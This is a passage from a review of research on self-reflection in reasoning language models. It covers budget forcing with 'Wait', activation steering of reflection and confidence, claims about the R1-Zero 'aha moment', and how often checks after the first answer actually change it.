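This study also comes closest to measuring whether models still check their work using different words when reflection words are banned. At the start of a reflection, Liu and colleagues forced each of the eight most probable first words in turn and let the model continue. In their example of a reflection that was not self-affirming, all eight openings led to further reflection, so banning "wait" there would hardly matter. At self-affirming reflections, some openings led to a check and others moved on with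 the solution, so a ban can change whether the model checks. The researchers tested only a few dozen reflections this way and don't report how often the model still checks under a ban.

A self-affirming reflection can repeat an error. One of the paper's examples asks how many ways there are to arrange 3 different mathematics books and 5 different English books on a shelf if each subject stays together. In the trace, the model writes "Wait", goes over an earlier calculation and affirms 4,320. The correct answer is 1,440, because the two subjects can be ordered in only 2 ways and the model multiplied by 6. Suppressing this reflection would have saved tokens but left the error, whereas a better check could have caught it.

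### Appending "Wait" when the model tries to stop

Muennighoff and colleagues instead made the model continue. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, to imitate 1,000 reasoning traces from a Gemini model, and called the result s1-32B. They then controlled the length of its traces with a technique they call budget forcing. They shortened traces by forcing the model to answer, and lengthened them by blocking the marker that ends the thinking and appending "Wait".

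In one example, s1-32B counts the letter r in "raspberry" and gets 2. After the forced "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3. Budget forcing raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of only two problems out of 30. The gains levelled off at six forced continuations, and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into loops.

Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different words by forcing the model to continue twice.

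| Text appended | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops normally | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The model solved one more AIME problem with "Wait" appended than with "Hmm". Appending a word rather than nothing made a larger difference, which suggests that the model needs a cue to continue usefully, but not necessarily "Wait".

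The paper also plots accuracy against the number of thinking tokens and gets a rising curve, like the one OpenAI published for o1. *It's Not That Simple: An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) argues that most of this curve comes from cutting traces short. Accuracy fell in the same way when Wu imposed lower and lower length limits on three other models, including two that had not been trained on reasoning traces. The rising curve therefore mainly shows that a model does worse when it has to answer before it has finished reasoning.

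Wu also tested repeated "Waits" on AIME 2024. With s1-32B, the accuracy was fairly steady for the first few, but this concealed changes in individual answers. After one "Wait" the model solved the first of two problems and not the second, and after two it was the other way round. Four other models gave these results, averaged over several runs:

| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers that the first "Wait" left unchanged |
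|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

Of the four models, only the R1 distillation was trained specifically as a reasoning model, and it almost never changed its answer. However, Wu let each model finish its response, then appended "Wait" and sent the conversation back. This is closer to asking for a second attempt than to extending a trace, so it does not exactly replicate budget forcing.

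Zhu and colleagues tested budget forcing on five models and also found mostly small gains, with much longer outputs. For the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.1% to 85.5% while the average length more than doubled, from 4,755 to 10,122 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 4.9 points on GPQA-Diamond but lost 1.3 on AIME 2024. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary instruction-following model, got worse on all three benchmarks.

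### Steering the activations

Zhu and colleagues' main experiment changed the model's activations and left the choice of words to the model. They collected the activations at the token just before each "wait", which is often a full stop. For comparison, they collected activations at the same kinds of token where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. The difference between the two averages is a direction *v*, which they call the self-reflection vector. During generation they changed each activation *h* in one layer to

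$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha \langle h, v \rangle v$$

The product ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how strongly the activation already points along *v*. A positive *α* amplifies that component and a negative one weakens it.

| Model and benchmark | Unsteered: accuracy / tokens | Reflection enhanced | Reflection suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.1% / 4,755 | 87.4% / 9,458 | 83.2% / 3,716 |
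| R1-Distill-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.2% / 6,118 | 33.5% / 8,132 | 27.3% / 5,229 |
| R1-Distill-7B, MATH-500 | 92.7% / 3,585 | 93.5% / 8,959 | 91.2% / 2,439 |
| R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2024 | 55.8% / 4,558 | 58.2% / 5,684 | 52.9% / 3,319 |

Enhancement raised accuracy in all four cases, and suppression lowered it. The paper's text says suppression often shortens outputs by more than half, but its results table, which also covers GPQA-Diamond, shows reductions of 11% to 32%. The researchers chose *α* using a tenth of each benchmark, or three problems for AIME.

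The vector encodes more than the word "wait". It differs substantially from the model's internal representation of that word, and a vector computed from GPQA-Diamond traces worked nearly as well on MATH-500 as one computed from mathematics traces. But activations just before "wait" may also reflect uncertainty or the end of a calculation, which the vector would pick up too.

The largest gains came from ordinary models. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 44.8% to 56.8% on MATH-500, and Llama 3.1 8B from 44.0% to 57.7%. Reflection may not explain these gains, because accuracy and length don't show whether the steered models corrected more mistakes. The models may instead have worked through the problem in more detail the first time, or more often given an answer that the grader could read. There is some sign of the second possibility in the GPQA-Diamond scores, where the smaller R1 distillation rose from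 14.0% to 18.9%, both below the 25% that guessing would give.

### Recovering from unhelpful thoughts

In most of these experiments, the researchers don't know whether a trace contains a mistake at the point where they intervene. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, made sure that there was something to correct. They started the model's trace with text of their own choosing and let it continue from there. They used four kinds of text:

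- uninformative rambling with no content specific to the question
- an irrelevant thought, taken from a trace about a different question
- a misdirecting thought, which solves a slightly altered version of the question
- an incorrect thought, which works on the right question and reaches a wrong answer

The researchers tested five R1 distillations with 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding problems. When asked whether a given thought was helpful, most of the models recognised the first three kinds as unhelpful, but all had great difficulty recognising incorrect thoughts. When the researchers placed the same thoughts at the start of the models' own reasoning traces, accuracy dropped for every kind, by up to 92% of its original value.

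Larger models were not better at recovering from inserted thoughts. When only the first 10% of an irrelevant thought was inserted, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, although the larger models were better at recognising such thoughts.

Telling the models in the prompt to find and correct their mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the inserted thought raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points after incorrect thoughts and complete misdirecting ones, and by 2 to 13 points in the other cases. Even so, after incorrect and misdirecting thoughts, the models were at most about half as accurate as when they started from scratch.

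These gains are far larger than those from budget forcing, perhaps because the mistakes were not the model's own. The incorrect thoughts came from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation, and a larger model may be able to detect a smaller one's errors. A model that has just finished its own solution may repeat the reasoning that led to the error. The inserted thoughts also differ from the model's ordinary traces, which rarely switch to another question, so the experiment probably overstates how badly models recover in normal use.

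Yang and colleagues also read 30 traces in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed to recover from a short irrelevant thought. In 28 of them, the model continued in the style of the inserted text. It reconsidered at least once in 29 of the 30, but it only re-examined its current line of reasoning and did not detect that it was working on the wrong question.

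## The "aha moment"

An aha moment is a change of strategy that is said to lead a model to a correct answer it would otherwise have missed. A model can re-examine its reasoning many times without making such a change. The term entered this field through a trace by R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without examples of reasoning to imitate. Researchers still disagree about whether such moments occur and whether they help.

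### What DeepSeek reported

In that trace, an intermediate version of R1-Zero works on a problem that asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x, \qquad a > 1$$

The model squares both sides twice and gets *x*⁴ − 2*ax*² − *x* + (*a*² − *a*) = 0. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", goes back to the original equation and starts squaring again.

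Guo and colleagues presented this as a sign that the model had learned, from rewards alone, to spend more thinking time on a problem by re-evaluating its first approach. They also described an aha moment in the training itself, a sudden increase in the model's use of "wait". By their count, the word was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The higher cap on output length after step 8,200 may explain part of the increase.

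The trace is weak evidence of insight, because the part that the paper prints contains a reflection but no correction or strategy shift. The equation with *x*⁴ is correct, so there was no mistake to fix, and the restart uses the same method. The model still has to solve the equation, for example by factoring it into (*x*² − *x* − *a*)(*x*² + *x* + 1 − *a*) = 0, but the printed part ends before any such step and before an answer.

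### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Within days of R1-Zero's release, several groups repeated its training on small models and reported aha moments in them too. A pilot study by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, tested whether the behaviour was new by examining base models, which have only learned to predict text.

The researchers gave each model 500 questions from the training set of MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. They sampled eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens). They searched each model's 40,000 responses for phrases such as "recheck", "try again" and "let's think again". They left out "wait" because it doesn't reliably signal reflection.

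Base models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math families all produced such phrases, but Llama-3.1-8B produced none. The Qwen2.5 models used them most, and most open replications of R1-Zero started from Qwen2.5. Many of the aha moments reported in those replications may therefore have been present before training began.

Liu and colleagues also read responses by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found four kinds of reflection. Sometimes the model confirmed a right answer, and sometimes it corrected a wrong idea. At other times it introduced an error, such as changing a correct *x* = 12 to *x* = 4, or reflected repeatedly without reaching an answer. The researchers call reflection superficial when it doesn't improve the solution.

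They conclude that base models are prone to superficial reflection, because most of the phrases Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B produced were in wrong responses. But this compares counts, not rates. If 70% of a model's responses are wrong, about 70% of the phrases will be in wrong responses even if reflection has nothing to do with correctness.

In one of the pilot study's experiments, reinforcement learning did improve the model's results. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers into an equation that equals a target. A response earned 0 if the scoring program couldn't read its answer, 0.1 if the answer was readable but wrong, and 1 if it was right. Until step 88, the model mainly learned to finish within the token limit and format its answer, and its responses got shorter. It then found the right answer more often by trying more combinations,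 and its responses got longer again. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a change from superficial to effective reflection.

A longer response doesn't necessarily contain more reflection. In one training run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems, the number of reflection phrases did not rise and fall with response length. The run was still in progress when the results were published.

The pilot study left out DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that R1-Zero started from. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), by the same group, tested it and found aha moments there too. This is less surprising because DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on web pages that included answers by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning appears to have made an existing behaviour much more common.

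That leaves open whether the behaviour is useful. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied why the same reinforcement learning on Countdown improved Qwen2.5-3B far more than Llama-3.2-3B. They looked for four behaviours: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed them before this training, while Llama mostly lacked them.

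They then trained Llama on examples containing these behaviours before starting reinforcement learning, and it improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as those with right ones, as long as they contained the behaviours, while filler of the same length did not help. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers added the behaviours themselves. But Countdown is a game of trial and error, so backtracking is probably more useful there than in most mathematics. The result is also about what a model can learn from, and doesn't show how often a change of direction prevents a wrong answer.

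### Defining an aha moment across training

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tried to measure this directly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with the algorithm used for R1-Zero and saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 50 steps. Each of 20 checkpoints answered the same questions eight times at each of four temperatures. The questions were the 500 problems of MATH-500, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which the solver slides vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics. In total they collected over a million traces.

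Their definition of an aha moment applies to a question *q* and a checkpoint *k*, not to a single trace. *P*ₖ(*q*) is the probability that checkpoint *k* answers *q* correctly, and *S*ₖ(*q*) is the probability that its trace contains a shift. An aha moment must meet three conditions:

- **Prior failures:** *P*ᵢ(*q*) < *δ*₁ for every earlier checkpoint *i*.
- **Prior stability:** *S*ᵢ(*q*) < *δ*₂ for every earlier checkpoint *i*.
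- **Performance gain:** *P*ₖ(*q* | shift) − *P*ₖ(*q*) > *δ*₃.

Each threshold is 0.125 by default. Since the researchers estimate each probability from eight traces, a single right answer or a single shift at any earlier checkpoint rules out an aha moment. A model that regularly solved a question by changing its approach would therefore never have an aha moment on that question. The definition covers only useful behaviour that is new in training, which is a much narrower category than useful changes of strategy within a trace.

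The third condition is easier to meet. In several of the paper's examples, only one of the eight traces contains a shift, and it is also the only correct one. Accuracy is then 100% for traces with a shift and 12.5% for all traces, a gain of 87.5 points. With only one such trace, the gain could easily be a coincidence, although the paper describes an additional significance test.

At a temperature of 0.7, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found aha moments in 0.45% to 2.80% of question-checkpoint pairs, depending on the first two thresholds. The higher figures can't be right if the third condition applied. Each aha moment requires at least one correct trace that contains a shift, and the paper's results imply only about 330 such traces at this temperature. Even if each came from a different pair, they would cover only 1.5% of the 22,600 pairs. The higher figures therefore seem to include cases without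 any gain, which would make true aha moments rarer than reported.

### Shifts and accuracy

Most of the paper's results concern shifts in general, a broader category than strategy shifts. To count as a shift, a passage needed both an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "I was wrong", and a material revision of the plan. The revision could be a new method, a new candidate answer or the correction of an earlier idea. A program searched the traces for cues, and GPT-4o judged the traces that had one.

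The last column of the table compares traces for the same question. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro used a regression that gives each question its own baseline.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with / without a shift | Gap in points | Gap with question effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 14.4% / 32.7% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 28.2% / 66.1% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
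| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 28.2% / 45.7% | −17.6 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 20.1% / 9.6% | +10.5 | +3.3 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | about 0% / about 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Over all traces, 6.31% contained a shift, but about 70% of those shifts were in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. Without Rush Hour, the rate is 2.8%. Rush Hour also distorts the overall accuracies, which are 6.6% for traces with a shift and 29.0% for traces without one. Excluding Rush Hour, they would be about 22% and 40%.

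In mathematics, question difficulty explains more than half of the raw gap for each of the three models, and nearly four fifths for Qwen2.5-7B. A negative gap remains, but its size is uncertain. Separate estimates for Qwen2.5-1.5B at the four temperatures range from −0.3 to −6.2 points, all smaller in magnitude than the combined estimate of −8.3.

Shifts also did not become helpful as training went on, or reliably helpful when the model was uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the trace. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In the 20% of mathematics traces with the highest entropy, the raw gap was −7.4 points, compared with −22.9 in the rest.

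### The crossword exception

A cryptic clue combines a definition with wordplay. "Shoe liner at home on fish" gives INSOLE, because "at home" can mean IN and a sole is a fish. Solvers often have to drop one reading of a clue and try another, so shifts would plausibly help here.

The evidence for this is poor. The 10.5-point advantage shrinks to 3.3 points after accounting for question effects, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Another table in the paper covers the same number of crossword traces but gives a raw gap of −6.2 points, so even the sign is in doubt.

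The prompt may also have produced some of the shifts. It contains solved examples and an instruction to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check fails. One of the examples is the INSOLE clue, whose solution includes a false start and a re-evaluation. The same clue was in the test set, and one of the paper's examples of an aha moment repeats the prompt's solution almost word for word.

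One leaked clue could have a large effect. At a temperature of 0, where the crossword advantage was greatest, about 72 of the traces with a shift reached the right answer. The eight samples for each question are practically identical at that setting, so there are only about nine different traces among them.

### Do the results apply to large reasoning models?

The three models in the table are ordinary instruction-following models after a short period of reinforcement learning. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500 only from 31% to 35%. The mathematics prompt also limited each output to 750 tokens, whereas R1-Zero could use tens of thousands. With so few tokens, a model may not be able to finish a second approach even if it has found a good one.

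d'Aliberti and Ribeiro therefore tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o as well, but the paper gives two incompatible rates for R1 on MATH-500. The main table says that 4.96% of its traces contained a shift, while the text says 0.00% to 0.25%. The detailed results in the appendix range from 4.70% to 5.17%, so the higher rate is probably the intended one. An earlier version of the paper, based on far fewer traces, had found shifts in 0.4% to 0.6%.

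Even 5% is surprisingly low for a model whose traces contain so much reconsideration, and the method probably misses many shifts. The judge received at most the first 4,096 characters of a trace, or roughly 700 words. Zhai and colleagues found that R1's traces on some MATH-500 topics average more than twice that length, so the limit would have cut off much of a trace that long. The judge also had instructions to be conservative because "these events are rare", and any uncertain case counted as no shift.

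People don't agree well about what a shift is, either. The average kappa between two human labellers was 0.42. GPT-4o matched the labellers' majority vote with a kappa of 0.79, but on only 20 traces. The paper's own rates also vary. At a temperature of 0.7, the main analysis found shifts in 2.2% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics traces, while a robustness check that required only a cue found them in 1.2%, although a looser test should have found more.

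The study therefore gives good evidence that explicit changes of plan rarely accompany right answers in small models with short traces, but little evidence about how often R1 changes strategy in a long trace or how often that helps.

### A second pass

The paper's most positive result came from forcing the model to reconsider. After the model gave its first answer, the researchers queried it again and added the text "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."

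| Model and task | First pass | Second pass | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (subset) | 55.1% | 61.1% | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics (subset) | 44.2% | 40.0% | −4.2 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 8.41 points in mathematics. The second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. Random variation between samples can't explain the gain, because a fresh answer to the same prompt would on average be just as accurate as the first.

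But the second pass may have helped for reasons unrelated to the cue. If the model could see its first attempt, as the paper's description suggests, it had a draft to work from and another 750 tokens. It could finish a solution that had been cut off or repair an answer that the grader couldn't read. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro report no second pass without a cue, so it is unknown how much of the gain is due to reconsideration. They tried three other wordings of the cue, but all three told the model that its reasoning might be wrong.

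A suitable control would show the model its first attempt, give it the same number of tokens and ask neutrally for a final answer. The closest comparison so far is Muennighoff and colleagues' budget-forcing test, in which s1-32B did better on MATH-500 when "Wait" was appended than when no word was added. That suggests a cue can matter, but s1-32B is a different kind of model and the difference is small. The loss for Llama shows that a request to reconsider doesn't help every model.

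The second pass helped most where the first had been uncertain. In a larger set of mathematics traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose by 15.4 points in the highest-entropy fifth and by 5.8 points in the rest. The uncertain traces had more errors to fix, but this only partly explains the difference, because the net gain was 19% of first-pass errors in the uncertain group and 9% in the other. However, entropy no longer clearly predicted success on the second pass once the researchers accounted for the question and for whether the first answer was right. Entropy may mostly identify the kinds of question on which a second attempt helps.

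### Other evidence

*Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable. It associates aha moments with a more human-sounding, self-reflective tone and with expressions of uncertainty that vary with problem difficulty. It also finds fewer collapses into repetition on hard problems. Avoiding these collapses could be a real benefit, since most of the truncated outputs that Huang and colleagues examined were loops. But the same training could teach a model both to write reflective text and to finish long traces, without the first causing the second. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro cite the same paper as evidence that many cues introduce only shallow self-correction or filler.

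Results for vision-language models are less encouraging. *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025) sampled several answers from models trained with reinforcement learning and compared majority voting, which picks the most common answer, with having the model check its own answers and pick the best. Majority voting improved accuracy considerably more, and aha moments brought no measurable gain. A model that can't reliably identify which of its answers is right will also have trouble recognizing when to abandon an approach.

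An aha moment requires more than recognising a bad approach. AhaPro (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, separates noticing a conflict, finding a better idea and adopting it. In a rebus, the arrangement of words or pictures stands for a phrase, so "I" written below "stand" means "I understand". A model could notice that its first reading doesn't work but find no other, or it could find the right reading and still give the old one. The second failure occurred in the skater trace described earlier, where the model worked out the correct direction and then answered with another. Scoring only the final answer would not distinguish these failures.

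### Why studies disagree

A shift usually follows a sign of trouble, which can make helpful shifts look harmful even when researchers compare traces for the same question. Suppose two models each answer one question 100 times. For both, a shift after a mistake raises the chance of a right answer from 10% to 40%. The models differ mainly in how often they make a mistake.

| | Model that is usually right at first | Model that is usually wrong at first |
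|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no shift | 60 of 60 right | 10 of 10 right |
| Mistake, then a shift | 8 of 20 right | 16 of 40 right |
| Mistake, no shift | 2 of 20 right | 5 of 50 right |
| Accuracy with a shift | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy without a shift | 77.5% | 25% |

Shifts appear to lower the first model's accuracy by 37.5 points and raise the second's by 15, although they are equally useful to both. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's raw results follow this pattern. The gap was most negative for Qwen2.5-7B, the most accurate model, and smaller in the uncertain traces, where accuracy was lower. A negative gap therefore can't show that the shifts did harm, though these results don't show that they helped either.

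The studies also measured different things under similar names.

| Study | What was counted | Models | Control for difficulty | What the judge saw | Association with right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (pilot study) | Reflection phrases, excluding "wait" | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before reinforcement learning | None | No judge; keyword search | Most phrases in wrong responses |
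| d'Aliberti and Ribeiro | A cue with a material change of plan | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Question effects | Problem and up to 4,096 characters of the trace | Negative in mathematics, unclear in crosswords |
| Sourav and Balwani | Share of sentences that backtrack | Llama3 and OLMo2 | Same logic formula | No judge; rules based on wording | Negative |
| Feng and colleagues | Share of the trace that reviews earlier material | Ten reasoning models | Each question's average subtracted | Trace divided into chunks | Negative for most models |
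| Nyandwi and colleagues | Any explicit revision of an earlier statement | Qwen3-4B, thinking version | Comparison within each question | Trace and the correct answer | Positive (+27 points) |

The positive result in the last row differs from the others in three ways. The judge knew the correct answer, which may have biased the labels. The model was trained for long reasoning, so it may have been better at recovering from mistakes than the small models in the second row. One brief correction was enough for a trace to receive the label, whereas the studies of backtracking and review measured how much of a trace went into reconsideration.

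Controlling for question difficulty isn't enough to isolate the effect of a shift in reasoning, because traces for the same question can still differ in whether they contain a mistake. Researchers would need to compare traces that contain the same mistake, with and without a shift after it. They can create these by regenerating the trace from just before the shift. A probe can help show whether the model's expected answer changed at that point.

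## Checking after the first answer

Deciding whether a passage counts as a change of strategy requires interpretation. Changes of answer are easier to study because a program can check whether each candidate answer in a trace is correct. The first candidate also separates the work that led to an answer from the checking that followed. *First Try Matters* therefore defines a reflection as the text between two successive candidate answers. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes any reconsideration before the first candidate.

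There are five types of reflection under this definition. The examples are from the divisor problem, where the right answer is 24.

| Transition | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 24, then 24 | Confirms a right answer |
| Wrong to the same wrong | 6, then 6 | Confirms an error |
| Wrong to right | 6, then 24 | Corrects an error |
| Wrong to a different wrong | 6, then 22 | Replaces one error with another |
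| Right to wrong | 24, then 22 | Introduces an error |

The paper calls the first two types confirmatory and only the third corrective.

### How often the answer changes

The researchers collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including an updated version of DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, picked out the lines in each trace that stated an answer or a value one trivial step away from it. Four people reviewed 426 of these lines and accepted 94%. They saw only lines the model picked out, so the review doesn't show how many it missed.

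Over 90% of the reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, although the paper's detailed token counts imply about 15% to 41%. This later text raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The researchers also tested what happens when Qwen3-8B stops thinking at its first candidate answer. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to end the thinking at the first one.

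| Problems | Candidates per trace | Tokens before / after the first candidate | Accuracy of first candidate | Accuracy when stopped there | Accuracy of full rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4.3 | 10,723 / 3,676 | 81.7% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.7 | 12,254 / 3,705 | 67.9% | 65.0% | 70.8% |
| AMC | 5.8 | 6,597 / 3,472 | 91.6% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 6.1 | 7,492 / 3,326 | 72.7% | 76.9% | 80.3% |
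| MATH-500 | 6.9 | 2,522 / 2,345 | 92.2% | 94.4% | 97.4% |

Stopping at the first candidate saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average. The researchers then trained a second small model to predict from the question alone whether checking would help. On problems where it predicted a benefit, they stopped at the third candidate instead. This reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and the token saving to 24.5%.

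Models check more on easier problems. This checking was useful on the easiest set, MATH-500, where stopping at the first candidate answer raised Qwen3-8B's error rate from 2.6% to 5.6%. The paper nevertheless describes the pattern as counterintuitive and concludes that the amount of reflection is poorly matched to difficulty.

On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the model was more accurate when stopped at its first candidate answer than the first candidates themselves were. Some candidates marked wrong may have been extracted incorrectly, or may have been partial answers that the model completed in its response. If so, the difference between first and final accuracy overstates how much the checks corrected. The detector may also have missed some first candidates and stopped the model at a later one.

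### What the percentages leave out

The 2% figure is a share of reflections, not of traces. A trace with eight candidate answers has seven reflections, so if 2% of reflections are corrective, up to 14% of such traces could contain a correction. The share would be lower if some traces contained more than one correction.

The figure also does not measure how often a check catches an error, because it includes reflections on answers that were already right. If 80% of candidates are right, corrections that make up 2% of all reflections make up 10% of the reflections that follow a wrong candidate. The pooled figures give AIME extra weight because the researchers sampled each AIME problem 32 times and each MATH-500 or OlympiadBench problem once. As a result, 60 AIME problems supply 56% of the rollouts.

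The largest omission is everything the model writes before its first candidate answer. Suppose the divisor trace had read "I multiply the exponents. Wait, I have to add one to each first: 4 × 3 × 2 = 24." The model would have corrected the same mistake, but 24 would be its first candidate, and the correction would count as part of a successful first try. So the finding that first answers mostly decide the outcome doesn't rule out a lot of useful self-correction before them.

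### Training on traces with more checking

It is puzzling that models trained on traces full of checks do so well if checks rarely change the answer. To investigate, the researchers took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended in the right answer and stated it more than six times. They cut each trace after each of its first six candidate answers and had the model that wrote it produce a response from there. The response gave a different answer from the candidate at the cut in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

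This produced six training sets, which the researchers trimmed to 28 million tokens each. The set with the shortest traces had 6,754 questions and the one with the longest had 3,405. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the traces in each set.

Models trained on Qwen3-8B traces with six candidate answers each were 4.05 points more accurate on average than models trained on traces with one. First answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later checks for only 0.3. The models didn't use more tokens before their first answer, so longer initial reasoning can't explain the improvement. The researchers suggest that the extra checks show a model several ways to solve the same problem.

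The results with R1's traces were less one-sided. Later checks accounted for 1.15 points of the 3.8-point gain, or about 30%. The choice of traces also limits what this experiment can show about correction. Every trace repeated the right answer many times, so most of the added checks must have confirmed it, and a model can't learn to fix wrong answers from examples that contain hardly any wrong answers.

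A second experiment addressed this by varying the proportion of traces with at least one wrong-to-right reflection from 0% to 100%. Neither accuracy nor the rate of correction rose as the proportion increased. In all the trained models, a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one about 4% to 6% of the time. However, a trace needed only one correction to count, so even in the 100% set, most reflections may have just confirmed an earlier answer.

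Reinforcement learning also appears to improve first answers more than it improves later checks. After this training, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one, while the contribution of later checks rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

### Confidence and the decision to check again

Cheng and colleagues studied what makes a model check an answer again rather than stop. They counted answer proposals, which are sentences where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly end its reasoning. "Maybe the answer is 24" doesn't qualify, so their count misses answers the model only considered. About 87% of the traces proposed only one answer value, so at most about 13% moved from one proposed answer to another, for better or worse.

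To measure confidence, they added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" after a proposal and averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. They computed a confidence direction from the activations at the end of this sentence for 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence proposals, using the same method Zhu and colleagues used for their self-reflection vector. Adding this direction to the activations should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident. For comparison, they also computed a commitment direction from final proposals and earlier ones.

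They first changed the activations only at the last token of a proposal and measured the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or something similar. They also measured how each direction changed the confidence rating when they applied it at the end of the rating sentence.

| Model | Probability of "Wait" and similar words, confidence raised / lowered | Rating, confidence direction added / subtracted | Rating, commitment direction added / subtracted |
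|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −0.22 / +0.36 | +1.2 / −3.5 | +0.6 / −0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.22 / +0.42 | +1.0 / −3.3 | +0.6 / −0.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.34 / +0.40 | +0.9 / −5.2 | +0.3 / −0.3 |

The confidence direction controlled these words about as well as the commitment direction, which came directly from examples of stopping and continuing. But the commitment direction barely changed the ratings. It seems to act closer to the choice of words, since it promotes tokens such as "However" and "But", while Olmo's confidence direction promotes "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other.

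The effect lasted beyond the next word. When the researchers kept adding the confidence direction after a proposed answer that wasn't the last, the models went on to propose 4.2 fewer answers and write about 1,300 fewer tokens on average. Subtracting the direction led to 4.8 more proposals and about 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, which suggests that most of these checks were unnecessary.

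Raising confidence from the start of the trace was riskier. It shortened responses by 8% to 20%, but Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens restored most of the lost accuracy but kept only about half of the reduction in length. This fits the distinction between correcting the work that leads to an answer and re-checking the answer itself, since greater confidence could suppress both.

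These interventions show that confidence can control checking, but not that it normally does. Without steering, the ratings were only weakly correlated with whether the model stopped (a rank correlation of 0.15, where the highest possible value was about 0.59). Activations along the confidence direction tracked stopping much better in Olmo and Qwen3, but not at all in the R1 distillation. Cheng and colleagues also found traces in which the model gave up and chose an answer because it had already spent so much time.

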